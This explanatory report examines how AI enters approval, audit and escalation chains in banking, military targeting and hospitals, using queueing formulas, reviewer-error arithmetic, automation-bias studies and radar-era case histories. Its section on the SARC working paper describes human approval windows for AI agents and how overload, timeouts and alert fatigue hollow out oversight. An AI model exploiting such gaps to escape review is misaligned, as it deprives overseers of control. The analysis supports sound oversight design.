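# Adding advanced AI to existing approval, audit and escalation chains

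## Approval, audit and escalation chains, and where AI enters them

An approval chain is the fixed sequence of people or offices that must agree before an organisation acts. Banks use one to stop suspicious payments, air forces to choose what to bomb, and hospital wards to decide which patient goes to intensive care. Most of these chains are older than the artificial intelligence (AI) that organisations now add to them, often without redesigning the chain. Silver, Sick and colleagues (2026), four serving US officers, complain in *Cognitive Warfare and Organizational Design* that even large companies use AI to speed up existing processes without changing how the work is organised. The software goes in at one point, and the people, forms and deadlines around it stay the same. Whether the organisation then decides sooner or better depends on where the software goes in and on what the people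 later in the chain can still check.

### Approval, escalation and audit in one bank payment

Approval means that someone with the right to refuse agrees to an action before the organisation takes it. Escalation means passing a case up to someone with more authority or expertise, or out to another body. In an audit, someone who did not make the decision checks afterwards whether it was right and properly made.

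Suppose a bank customer in Britain orders a transfer of £8,000 to an account she has never paid before, and the bank's monitoring software flags it. According to *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024), from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the British regulator, the bank may hold the money until the end of the fourth business day after it received the order, but only if it has reasonable grounds by the end of the first business day to suspect fraud by someone other than the customer. The flag alone is not enough, because an unusual payment is, in the regulator's words, "only a basis for further enquiry". An employee therefore has to look at it and perhaps telephone the customer, the receiving bank or the police. The bank normally has to tell the customer about the hold and the reason for it by the end of that first day. It must release the money as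 soon as it is satisfied, and it owes her any interest or charges that the delay causes.

The approval in this case is the decision to release or refuse the payment. An employee who cannot settle the matter escalates it. Escalation is described in more detail in the US, where bank examiners work from a common manual published by the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC). In the chapter *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements* (BSA is the Bank Secrecy Act, the US law against money laundering), the council asks each bank to define a path from first detection to the end of the investigation. Investigators write up their findings and usually forward them to a final decision-maker, a person or a committee, who decides whether to escalate the matter outside the bank by sending the government a suspicious activity report. The bank does not have to prove a crime,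 because investigating crime is the job of the police.

The audit comes much later. FFIEC's *Assessing the BSA/AML Compliance Program* calls for testing by people who take no part in the function they test and who report directly to the board, and gives every 12 to 18 months as an example interval. An auditor may find that the bank should have stopped the £8,000 payment, but by then the money has gone, and the finding can only change how the bank treats similar payments in future.

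The British and US deadlines start at different points, which matters once alerts pile up. In Britain the time runs from when the bank receives the order, and the bank loses this power to hold a flagged payment if nobody has examined it by the close of the next business day. A US bank has 30 calendar days to file its report, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect. FFIEC counts that period from when a review concludes that the activity is suspicious, not from the automated flag, and asks only that the review take a "reasonable" time. A shortage of reviewers would therefore tend to result in flagged frauds going through in Britain and late reports in the US.

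### Six steps

Very different organisations use the same six steps: detect, sort, recommend, approve, act and audit. A person or system notices a possible case, someone ranks the cases and discards the harmless ones, and someone proposes what to do. A person with the authority to decide then approves or refuses, the organisation acts, and someone checks later. Escalation can happen between any two of these steps, so it is not a separate step.

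The military version comes from *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in Washington that describes the cycle US forces use to plan air strikes. This cycle is one form of what soldiers call the kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. The hospital column below describes an ordinary ward in general terms.

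| Step | Flagged payment | Planned air strike | Hospital ward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Software or a clerk notices an unusual transfer | Sensors and intelligence reports point to a possible target | A nurse measures pulse, breathing and blood pressure and finds a change |
| Sort | An analyst closes harmless alerts and ranks the rest | Staff develop, nominate and rank targets in one list | A risk score shows which patients need attention first |
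| Recommend | An investigator writes up the findings and proposes an outcome | Planners match weapons, aircraft and crews to targets | The nurse or a junior doctor proposes treatment or a transfer |
| Approve | A final decision-maker releases, refuses or reports | A commander approves the air tasking order, which assigns the day's missions | A senior doctor agrees or declines |
| Act | The bank pays, refuses or files | Crews fly the missions | Staff give the drug or move the patient |
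| Audit | Independent testers examine past decisions | Analysts assess the damage; an inquiry may follow | Colleagues review the case afterwards |

The air tasking cycle takes 72 hours from the commander's guidance to the start of the missions. Within that time, guidance takes 12 hours, developing and ranking targets takes 24, matching weapons and aircraft to them takes 30 (the first 12 of which overlap with the ranking), and writing the order takes 6. The target list locks 36 hours before the missions begin, so the commander has in effect settled what to hit long before the order that sends the aircraft. Urgent targets go through a separate, faster process, which can handle only a few because few aircraft are on standby for it.

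The last row is the weakest match. Damage assessment establishes what a strike did to its target, and armies use the results to draw up the next target list. Establishing whether the site should have been a target requires a separate inquiry, which armies mostly open after something has gone visibly wrong.

One person may carry out several steps. FFIEC notes that in a small bank one employee may read the alerts, research them and complete the report. On a ward at night, the same doctor may recommend and approve an action within a minute. This makes the chain quick, but it also means fewer checks by a second person than the table suggests.

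### Why organisations built such chains

Attention is scarce in any hierarchy, so a chain lets junior people settle the many easy cases and leaves the few hard ones to senior people. This works only while the number of cases stays within the organisation's review capacity, meaning the number its people can properly examine in a given time. An organisation can stay within that capacity by flagging fewer cases, and regulators evidently expect banks to be tempted to do so. The FFIEC instructs examiners that banks should not set the volume of alerts solely to match their existing staff.

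Chains also keep subordinates under control. The person who proposes an action may have aims that the person answerable for it doesn't share, such as a better career or less work. Giving someone higher up the right to refuse limits the damage.

Federal law also requires a US bank to report transactions of $5,000 or more that it suspects of involving money laundering, and protects the bank and its employees from civil suits over those reports. To make someone accountable for this duty, the FFIEC wants written procedures that name the person or department responsible for each stage.

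A chain leaves a record of who decided what. The FCA expects firms to record the grounds for suspicion, the length of the delay, the value and the outcome for every delayed payment. In the US, the examiners' manual tells banks to write down their reasons for reporting or not reporting, but FinCEN (2025), the Treasury's financial-crime bureau, stated jointly with the bank regulators that banks are neither required nor expected to document a decision not to report. This saves work at the approval step, but if a bank stops writing these notes, auditors lose the material they would use to find misses (real cases that the chain let through).

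### Decision-support systems, and the step they enter

A decision-support system is software that gathers data and recommends actions but leaves the formal decision to a person. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco define the AI-enabled kind by six functions:

- **Ingest**: take in data of many kinds and keep a continuously updated store of it.
- **Generate**: draw from that store the information that suits each user's role.
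- **Enable**: let users build their own displays, reports and workflows.
- **Automate**: carry out many of the steps that follow a decision.
- **Share**: give other authorised users the same store of information, whole or in part.
- **Interface**: exchange data directly with existing systems, so that nobody has to retype it.

The six functions cover more than the word "support" suggests, though none of them is an audit. Under the fourth function, for example, the US military's Maven system sends target data and fire orders to artillery units after a human approves them. Software of this type can work on every step from detection to action, with a person involved at some point in between.

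AI's effect on a chain depends heavily on where it enters. At the detection step, it determines which cases everyone else can see. FFIEC gives the example of a bank whose filter reacts only to daily cash transactions above $10,000, while people who want to avoid notice commonly deposit slightly less. Later reviewers can't correct that miss because the case never reaches them. Lowering the threshold catches these deposits but also produces many false alarms, which the analysts at the next step have to clear.

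AI that sorts or recommends can spare reviewers hours of searching, but it also creates a risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco worry that officers who learned to double-check reports may stop doing so because they assume that the system "already cross-checks everything".

The two analysts expect faster software to cut the time needed to allocate aircraft in the air tasking cycle from between 12 and 18 hours to perhaps a few. They expect writing the order to become a push-button job that takes only as long as people need to review and approve the result. These are forecasts for a system that does not yet exist. If they are right, human review will make up most of the time that remains in those two stages, and so become the obvious thing to cut. The analysts warn that AI does not speed up all steps equally,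 and that leaders impressed by the fast ones may underestimate the people and time that judgement needs. A bottleneck can also move to a step outside the chain. Artillery units that receive targets faster run out of ammunition sooner, unless someone speeds up the resupply too.

At the approval step, how the person and the software share the decision matters more than speed. Silver and colleagues distinguish full delegation, where the software decides alone; interaction, where the output of one is the input of the other, as in Maven; and aggregation, where each decides independently and a rule combines the two answers. Only aggregation provides an independent second opinion, and even then both may rely on the same faulty record and make the same error. The officers regret that highly centralised hierarchies may confine AI to an advisory role. However, their article does not address trust,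 ethics or hostile interference, so it cannot show whether that confinement also prevents mistakes.

An organisation could instead put AI at the audit step, where it would delay no one and could check every closed case rather than a sample, but its findings would come too late to help the case being checked.

### Formal and real authority

Keeping a person at the approval step preserves that person's right to decide but does not guarantee control over the outcome. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) call the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over decisions "real authority". They argue that real authority goes to whoever has the information.

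Their model has a superior, who holds the formal right, and a subordinate, who looks for projects and proposes one. The superior studies the projects herself and learns their value with probability *E*, which costs her more effort the higher it is. The subordinate learns their value with probability *e*. If she is informed, she picks her favourite project, worth *B* to her. If only he is informed, she accepts his favourite, which is worth on average *αB* to her, where *α* lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far their interests agree. Her expected payoff is

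*EB + (1 − E)eαB − the cost of E*.

The subordinate has real authority with probability *(1 − E)e*, the chance that he is informed and his superior is not. In this model, an uninformed superior does best to rubber-stamp his proposal, because anything she chose on her own would probably be worse.

The superior gains *(1 − αe)B* from one more unit of effort *E*, and she stops when the extra effort is no longer worth that gain. The better her subordinate is, the less reason she has to check. If *α* is 0.9 and he comes up with a proposal half the time, one more unit of checking is worth 0.55*B* to her. If he does so 95% of the time, it is worth 0.145*B*, about a quarter as much. Overload also reduces checking. With more subordinates to watch, each bit of attention is more of a burden, and she knows less about every case. Aghion and Tirole say urgency has a similar effect, and give the example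 of company directors and outside thesis examiners who get involved only when the finished document arrives and then have little choice but to pass it.

The model describes employees, and half of it does not apply to software. A fraud-detection program has no career to advance, so the parts about motivating the subordinate are irrelevant. The superior's side of the calculation still applies, with *α* measuring how well the program's proposals serve her aims. But the model understates the problem, because a superior who makes the effort learns the truth about every project, including those the subordinate never mentioned. An approver in a real chain often investigates with the same database and screen that produced the recommendation, so she can be diligent and still see only what the system has selected. In a bank, whoever sets the filter's thresholds holds a good part of the real authority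 over which payments the bank stops. FFIEC seems to recognise this in asking banks to generally require approval from the compliance officer or senior management for changes to monitoring systems.

One remedy is to let the subordinate act first and have the superior review the decision afterwards, which Aghion and Tirole call ex post validation. The superior then reverses a decision only when the gain outweighs the loss caused by the reversal, and lets smaller mistakes stand. That may be acceptable for a business project, but when an action cannot be undone, such as dropping a bomb, the superior can prevent it only by refusing beforehand.

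Four questions therefore apply to each case in which someone has added AI to a chain: which step became faster, which did not, what errors entered and what errors somebody caught, and who could have stopped the process with the time and information they had. For the £8,000 transfer, detection now takes moments, but the telephone call to the customer takes as long as before. A badly set filter can miss a fraud, and an employee who reaches the customer can clear a false alarm. That employee has until the end of the next business day to find grounds for holding the money.

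## How volume becomes delay and how reviews pass errors

Suppose the bank employee who checks flagged payments needs six minutes for each, including the phone call, so she can clear ten an hour. If the software flags eight an hour on average, she is idle for a fifth of the day. But the flags arrive unevenly. Five may come within ten minutes and then none for half an hour, and she cannot use the quiet time to work ahead. A queue therefore forms well before the number of cases reaches her capacity.

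### Delay at a single desk

Little's law, which the American operations researcher John Little proved in 1961, links the length of a queue to the delay. The average number of open cases, *L*, equals the rate at which cases arrive, *λ*, times the average time each case stays open, *W*:

*L = λW*.

This holds for almost any process that is stable in the long run, whatever order people take the cases in. If the employee has four open cases on average and eight arrive every hour, each case stays open for an average of half an hour. A manager can work out the average delay from the number of open cases and the arrival rate, without timing individual cases.

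Predicting the delay from the workload takes stronger assumptions. In the standard version, cases arrive at random and independently of each other, most reviews are short and a few are long, and one reviewer takes the cases one at a time. If *μ* is her capacity in cases per hour, the mean time from arrival to decision is

*W = 1/(μ − λ)*.

With a capacity of ten an hour, the formula gives these values:

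| Cases arriving per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Mean time to a decision | Average number of open cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 12 minutes | 1 |
| 8 | 80% | 30 minutes | 4 |
| 9 | 90% | 1 hour | 9 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 hours | 19 |
| 12 | 100% | no stable value | grows by 2 every hour |

When 9.5 cases arrive an hour instead of 8, the work grows by less than a fifth, but the delay quadruples to two hours. The review itself still takes six minutes. At 12 cases an hour, the backlog reaches about 16 by the end of an eight-hour shift and keeps growing until fewer cases come in or someone else helps.

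This is why a faster first step can lengthen the whole process. Suppose two analysts write up alerts for the employee, taking 15 minutes for each. Together they send her eight cases an hour, and each case takes 45 minutes in all. Then the bank buys software that writes up an alert in one minute. If the bank keeps the flow at eight an hour, the total falls to 31 minutes. If it uses the software to write up more alerts and sends her 9.5 an hour, the total rises to just over two hours. The analysts' slower pace had kept her from being overloaded. The bank may catch more fraud with the software, since nobody would have looked at the extra payments before, but everyone waits longer. AI-generated reports of flaws have overloaded software maintainers in the same way.

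### Several reviewers, and the time left to undo an action

For a team that shares one queue, the usual formula is Erlang C, after the Danish telephone engineer Agner Krarup Erlang. With *c* reviewers, the average wait before anyone opens a case is

*W_q = P_wait / (cμ − λ)*,

where *P_wait* is the probability that all reviewers are busy when the case arrives. With one reviewer, adding the time of the review itself gives back the simple formula above.

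Sharing a queue shortens delays a great deal. One reviewer can't keep up with 12 arrivals an hour, but with two the mean time per case is about 9 minutes. Ten reviewers who share 95 cases an hour are as busy as one who gets 9.5, yet a case takes about 16 minutes instead of two hours, because all ten are unlikely to get stuck at once. These gains require that any reviewer can take any case. If an organisation has only one lawyer or one Farsi speaker, cases that need that person wait in a single-reviewer queue, however large the team is.

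Whether a wait is acceptable depends on what happens in the meantime. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a working paper on controlling AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with software tools), compares the average wait with the "reversibility window", the time within which someone can still undo the action without the cost rising. If the wait is longer than the window, the human is only nominally in the loop. The paper's example is a purchase order of €50,000 or more, which the software holds for up to 600 seconds for a manager to approve, change or refuse. If nobody answers in time, the software refuses the order.

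The test is useful but too lenient, because it uses the average wait. A reviewer who can clear ten cases an hour keeps that average within those ten minutes if at most 6.25 cases arrive per hour. At that rate, about a third of cases still wait longer. To cut that share to one in twenty, she could accept only about two cases an hour and would spend four-fifths of her day waiting for work. Few organisations staff a desk like that, so in practice a good share of cases are decided by whatever rule applies when time runs out.

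Besanson wants requests that nobody reviews in time to be refused, since automatic approval would switch off human review exactly when the load is highest. Under the British payment rules, by contrast, a flagged payment that nobody examines in time goes through. Automatic refusal also has drawbacks, and it suits a purchase order better than a request for a hospital bed. Besanson's other remedies are more staff, an outright ban on the type of action, and earlier escalation. Earlier escalation is a doubtful remedy because a trigger that fires earlier will usually fire more often, and Besanson points out that a stricter trigger lengthens the queue.

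He tried out the framework on a simulated purchasing task, so the queueing part remains a calculation. Fraud attempts and air raids come in waves, which makes real queues longer than the formula predicts. The formula also holds the reviewer's speed constant however many cases are waiting, but people with a long queue tend to hurry, which shortens the delay and may let errors through.

### Approvals in series and in parallel

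Organisations often respond to errors by requiring another approval. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) analysed the effect of doing this when every reviewer sometimes accepts bad projects and sometimes rejects good ones. They compared a hierarchy, where everyone in the sequence must approve a project, with a polyarchy, where one approval is enough and a project rejected by one reviewer can still go to another.

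If each of *n* reviewers independently passes a case with probability *p*, a series passes it with probability *pⁿ* and a parallel arrangement with probability *1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*. Take three reviewers who each pass a bad case with probability 0.2 and a good one with probability 0.9:

| Rule | Bad cases that pass | Good cases that pass |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20% | 90% |
| All three must approve (series) | 0.8% | 73% |
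| Two of three must approve | 10.4% | 97% |
| Any one may approve (parallel) | 49% | 99.9% |

The series stops nearly all bad cases, but it also refuses 27% of the good ones. Which arrangement is best depends on how many bad cases there are and how much harm each kind of error does. If 100 of 1,000 cases are bad, a single reviewer passes 20 of them and refuses 90 good ones. Three reviewers in series pass about one bad case and refuse 244 good ones. That may be right for air strikes, but it would be terrible for calling a doctor to a patient who is struggling to breathe. A parallel rule, under which any nurse can make the call, makes more sense there.

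More reviewers also take more time. In *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) weighed the gain from further evaluations against their cost to derive the best size for each type of organisation and the best level of consensus in a committee. They counted the cost of evaluating, but in a busy chain each additional desk also adds a queue, and the figures above suggest that the wait can be many times longer than the evaluation.

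The numbers in the table hold only if the reviewers' errors are independent. If all three reviewers rely on the same database record and it is wrong, they make the same error, and the second and third signatures add nothing. If all three copy the record's verdict, and the record is as fallible as one reviewer, 20% of bad cases pass, 25 times the 0.8% that would pass with independent checks. If they copy the record in only one case out of ten and check independently in the other nine, 2.7% of bad cases pass, still more than three times the rate for independent checks. In military targeting, the shared source is often the target record, the database entry that identifies a site, which is why that record matters so much in the case of the Minab school in Iran, the site of a strike in February 2026.

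Reviewers can also weaken the chain without copying anything. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior checks less when her subordinate is better, and something similar may happen among people who sign one after another. If each of three reviewers counts on the other two and lets half of the bad cases through, 12.5% of the bad cases pass all three. This is better than one careful reviewer would do, but much worse than an outsider would expect from three signatures.

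### How often people follow wrong advice

Reviewers who see the same AI recommendation share a possible source of error, even when each works alone. The harm depends on how often they follow a wrong recommendation, and experiments on automation bias have produced very different estimates of that rate.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) reports an early large experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds per picture to tell their own side's aircraft from an enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. Whether the recommendation came from an AI system or a human analyst was random, as was whether it was right. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% among people with the least knowledge and experience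 of AI, 25% among those in the middle and 16% among those with the most. So people who knew a little about AI relied on it more than novices or experts did. Because some of the advice was correct, a changed answer was not necessarily an error.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the civilians in 9.0%. Those shares include trials in which the advice was right, so following it could not cause an error. For wrong advice alone, the rates estimated with the statistical model are 8.3% and 18.2%. The cadets also switched almost twice as often when the aid had undergone extensive testing as when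 it was still in testing, whereas the civilians switched about equally often in both cases.

This is encouraging for armies, but it does not prove that training made the difference. The cadets took the test three years later than the civilians and did much better in the practice rounds (77% correct against 52%), though the analysis adjusts for practice scores. Both groups left correct advice unused in about 45% of trials. Kahn and colleagues count this as algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's output in favour of one's own judgement, but some of it may just be confidence in a first answer.

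Studies of professionals doing their own work are a better guide to real chains, and nearly all of them come from medicine. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 trained pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI estimate in view. The AI improved their results overall, but they dropped a correct assessment of their own for a wrong one from the software at a rate of about 7%. Participants with more professional experience relied on the AI less.

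Other studies found much larger effects among beginners. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers each examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers gave an "unremarkable" rating 63% of the time without AI and 23% of the time with it. The rate fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers and did not change among very experienced ones. With only 30 readings per group, the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

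Experience doesn't always protect people so well. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, describes an older experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% and 20% correctly. An AI product that was wrong on 30% of cases would probably soon lose its users' trust, so these numbers are close to a worst case.

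A reviewer can also identify the problem correctly and still approve the wrong action. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports on trainee doctors who classified breast images and then chose a treatment plan. In 19.4% of the cases they had classified correctly despite a misleading AI estimate, they changed the treatment plan to fit the estimate. An audit of the classifications alone would not have detected these changes.

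These errors have to be weighed against the benefit of correct advice. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people who interpret X-ray images, accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. The software therefore improves average accuracy if it is right more than about a quarter of the time. For students, who gained 13.0 points from correct advice and lost 9.6 to wrong advice, it has to be right about 42% of the time. Most commercial products should easily exceed both rates. But average accuracy doesn't show whether reviewers make the same errors. Colleagues who use the same software might make the same mistake on the same image, which they probably wouldn't do if they worked without it.

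Laboratory studies may also exaggerate the effect. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks (2025)* sorted 13 results and found that the strong effects came from crowd workers with no stake in the task or from experts on tasks that were not theirs. The effect was weak or absent when experts did something close to their actual job. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, a randomised trial, general cardiologists reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of a language model's answers, but cardiologists working with the model caught most of them and made fewer errors overall. The effort required to correct an error also seems to matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected wrong AI suggestions less often when a correction took extra effort. An approval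 screen that requires one click to accept but a form to refuse creates the same condition in every case.

These experiments test reviewers one at a time. Kahn and colleagues leave team experiments to future work, so it's still unclear how often two or three reviewers in a row accept the same wrong recommendation.

The evidence on hurry is thin and mixed. In Rosbach and colleagues' experiment, pathologists working under time limits did not accept wrong advice more often, but they relied more on the AI and ended up further from the truth when they went wrong. Earlier studies cited in the paper point in both directions. If hurry does weaken checking, a manager who watches only the queue will miss it. Suppose the reviewer with 12 arrivals an hour cuts each review from six minutes to four and a half. Her capacity rises above 13 an hour, the backlog stops growing without limit, and cases take 45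 minutes on average. But if she and two colleagues in series now each pass 40% of bad cases instead of 20%, the chain lets through 6.4% of them, eight times as many as before.

### Few real cases among many alerts

In most monitoring work the real cases are rare, which changes the arithmetic again. Take 100,000 payments of which 0.1%, or 100, are fraudulent. Software that flags 90% of the frauds and 1% of the honest payments produces 90 real alerts and 999 false alarms. Only about one in twelve of the 1,089 alerts is real, even though the software is right about 99% of all payments. The general formula for the share of alerts that are real is

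*pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)*,

where *p* is the share of real cases, *d* the share of them that the software flags and *f* the share of harmless cases it flags by mistake. When *p* is small, *f* matters most. Catching every fraud would add only ten real alerts. Cutting the false flags from 1% to 0.1% of honest payments would leave 90 real alerts among 190.

At ten an hour, the 1,089 alerts take 109 hours to review, and 100 of those hours go to honest customers. Reviewing the alerts in series would remove most of the false ones. If each of the three reviewers from the earlier example passes on 90% of the real alerts and 20% of the false ones, 81 real and 200 false alerts remain after the first review, 73 and 40 after the second, and 66 and 8 after the third. The final list is almost 90% fraud, but producing it takes nearly 1,500 reviews and a third of the frauds are missed, ten by the software and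 another 24 by the reviewers.

That calculation uses the same error rates for every reviewer all day. This is generous, because someone who closed every alert unread would be right 92% of the time and have no backlog. Besanson warns of such alert fatigue, writing that too many escalations make operators less reliable. A higher threshold would leave staff less to review, but the software would miss more frauds. The cost of false alarms appears in the staffing budget every month, while most misses come to light only if a customer complains.

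### Passing up the exceptions

The standard model of escalation comes from the economist Luis Garicano, in *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000). Because knowledge is costly, people at the bottom learn to solve only the common problems and pass the exceptions to someone above. Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, use a version in which each worker can solve a share *z* of the problems that come up. An expert needs a fraction *h* of a worker's time per problem to help with each of the others, and can therefore support

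*n = 1 / (h(1 − z))*

workers. If *h* is one half and workers solve 80% of their problems, one expert supports ten of them. If they solve 95%, she supports forty.

On this model, AI that helps junior staff solve more cases relieves their seniors only if the number of cases stays about the same. Ten employees who handle 100 cases a day and solve 80% pass 20 to their senior. If software raises the share to 95% but the detection step starts to deliver 500 cases a day, they pass on 25. The senior person is then busier than before, and her cases are probably harder, since the software has dealt with the easier ones.

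Ide and Talamàs study an economy in which AI takes one of the levels itself. If the AI can work on its own and knows as much as a routine worker, it pushes some people up from routine work into problem-solving. The best experts then turn to supervising AI, and the people who remain in routine work get help from less knowledgeable colleagues than before. They see signs of this in investment banks, where junior analysts have less and less contact with senior partners. If the AI knows as much as an expert, it handles the exceptions, and the least expert problem-solvers move back into routine work. AI that is only allowed to advise benefits the least knowledgeable people most, but total output is lower than with AI that can act alone.

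These results describe firms that reorganise freely until everyone is in the most productive place. An army or a hospital that adds AI to one step but leaves ranks, staffing and sign-offs unchanged gets the change in workload without the reorganisation that absorbs it in the model. The model also places people and machines on a single scale of knowledge. *The Turing Valley (2024)* drops that assumption, so AI can be better than people at one kind of problem and worse at another. It is then not obvious who should escalate to whom, though people and AI together can solve problems that neither could solve alone.

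Garicano's model also assumes that workers know when they cannot solve a problem and ask for help, and this assumption matters more for safety. Junior analysts usually have some sense of when a problem is beyond them. But software often gives wrong answers in the same form as right ones. Unless someone has built in a reliable measure of uncertainty, nothing triggers the escalation, and the expert who could have caught the mistake never receives the case.

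## New sensors in old hierarchies: radar in 1940–41 and missile warning in 1979–83

Armed forces put fast detectors in front of slow chains of people long before they had AI. The cases below involve radar, infrared satellites and ordinary computers, none of which learned from data or recommended a decision. But they show how people in a chain cope with a new sensor that detects things from much further away and is sometimes wrong.

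### Britain, 1940

By 1940 the Royal Air Force (RAF) had a line of coastal radar stations known as Chain Home. Pre-war trials had shown that detection alone was not enough, because reports reached the fighters after the bombers had moved on. Hugh Dowding, the head of Fighter Command, therefore built what historians call the Dowding system, an organisation designed around radar.

When bombers approached Kent in August 1940, a radar operator read off their distance and bearing, estimated their height and number, and reported them by dedicated telephone line to the filter room at Fighter Command's headquarters near London. The next station along might report the same aircraft several miles from that position, so the filter room's staff plotted the reports on a large map, worked out which ones belonged together and combined them into a single corrected track. They telephoned the track to the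 operations rooms of Fighter Command, the regional group and the sectors (smaller areas, each with its own control room), where plotters moved counters across a map. The group controller chose the squadrons, and a sector controller ordered them into the air and steered them towards the bombers by radio.

By the usual estimate, it took about four minutes to get from radar screen to take-off order, including perhaps a minute of filtering. Bombers detected 80 miles out and flying at 200 miles an hour reached the coast in 24 minutes. A fighter squadron needed roughly 15 minutes to take off and climb to 20,000 feet. That left about five minutes to spare after the four for the order. If each controller had had to reconcile conflicting reports himself, or telephone Dowding for permission, the fighters would often have arrived too late.

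Controllers could also see at a glance which positions on the shared picture were out of date, because plotters used counters in the colour that the operations room clock showed for the current five minutes. The Observer Corps tracked aircraft by eye and ear over land, where the coastal radars could not detect them, and plotters added its reports to the same tables.

Radar could not distinguish British aircraft from German ones, which led to a fatal mistake in the first week of the war. People in the reporting chain mistook friendly aircraft over Essex for a raid, controllers sent up fighters to meet it, and plotters then marked some of those fighters as further raiders. Spitfires shot down two Hurricanes, killing one pilot. The RAF hurried to fit its fighters with transmitters that marked them as friendly on radar. Another device, pip-squeak, sent a regular radio tone so that ground stations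 could locate the fighters.

In the summer of 1940, every coastal radar report passed through one filter room, and a busy day could overload it. The RAF later divided the work among seven filter rooms, which shortened the queues but meant that no single team saw every report.

### Opana, 7 December 1941

The US Army in Hawaii had comparable radar and an information centre modelled on the British idea, but hardly any of the organisation needed to connect them. Two privates, Joseph Lockard and George Elliott, ran the radar at Opana, near the northern tip of Oahu. Their shift ended at 7 a.m., but the truck taking them to breakfast was late, so they left the set on for practice. At 7:02 they saw an unusually large echo about 130 miles to the north.

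The Opana operators telephoned the information centre at Fort Shafter. The switchboard operator, Private Joseph McDonald, at first thought everyone had gone, but then found Lieutenant Kermit Tyler. By about 7:20 Tyler had spoken to Lockard and told him not to worry about it. The operators followed the echo until about 7:40, when it disappeared behind the hills. The attack on Pearl Harbor began at 7:55, about 35 minutes after Tyler's decision, and nobody in the chain had used that time to act on the report.

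Tyler answered as he did because he knew that American bombers were due from California. The radio station had also played music all night, which he understood it did to help such flights find the island. Lockard did not tell him that the echo looked like more than 50 aircraft, far more than Tyler was expecting.

Several official inquiries examined the episode, including an Army board in 1944 and a joint committee of Congress in 1945–46. The plotters had left at 7 a.m., and no controller was on duty. The centre had no liaison officers from the navy or the bomber force that morning, so nobody there could say whose aircraft were in the air. Tyler was a fighter pilot on only his second turn at the centre, with almost no training for it. He had no rule for handling an unidentified contact. He also had no fighters ready to send, because the Army kept them on four hours' notice and had parked many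 of them close together to guard against sabotage.

Passing the report on would therefore not have put many fighters in the air in time, but half an hour is enough to man guns and close watertight doors on ships. The navy also had a warning, since the destroyer *Ward* had attacked a submarine near the harbour entrance at about 6:45 and reported it. That report was still being passed up a separate chain while Tyler was on the telephone. Each report had an innocent explanation on its own. Each could also have provided independent confirmation of the other, but no one had both, and the organisation had no place to bring them together.

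### The American ladder of conferences

By the late 1970s the danger was a missile attack, and the US had built several places where warning reports could be brought together. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), an investigation by two US senators, describes a system in which satellites detected the heat of a rocket motor shortly after launch and ground radars then tracked the missile. Because the two relied on different physical effects, a false signal in one was unlikely to appear in the other.

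The information went to four command posts. The main one belonged to NORAD, the joint US–Canadian command that watches for an attack on North America. The others were at the Pentagon, at a reserve site in Maryland, and at the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers. All four received data directly from the satellites and from a radar used to detect submarine-launched missiles. Data from the other radars went only to NORAD, which sent its analysis to the other three posts.

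If anything looked like a launch, the command posts began a telephone conference, and a serious case moved up a ladder of three:

| Conference | Who takes part | Purpose | Number, January 1979 to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display | Duty officers at the command posts | Decide whether the data show a threat | 3,703 routine, 147 for possible threats to North America |
| Threat assessment | Senior officers, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Judge the threat and start protecting the forces | 4 |
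| Missile attack | All senior officials, including the president | Put the case before the president | None, then or earlier |

Duty officers held about four display conferences a day in 1979 and twelve a day in the first half of 1980. They held roughly one threat assessment conference for every thousand display conferences. The lower steps spared senior officers a great deal of work. No alert had ever been the start of an attack, so staff had only false alarms to learn from, whereas in fraud detection a few alerts are real.

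All the routine conferences followed either a real sensor detection or a change in a sensor's position or settings. NORAD estimated that computers or communications equipment produced false information two or three times a year, but it kept no record of these incidents before June 1980. It therefore had good figures on its sensors but almost none on the equipment between them and the people.

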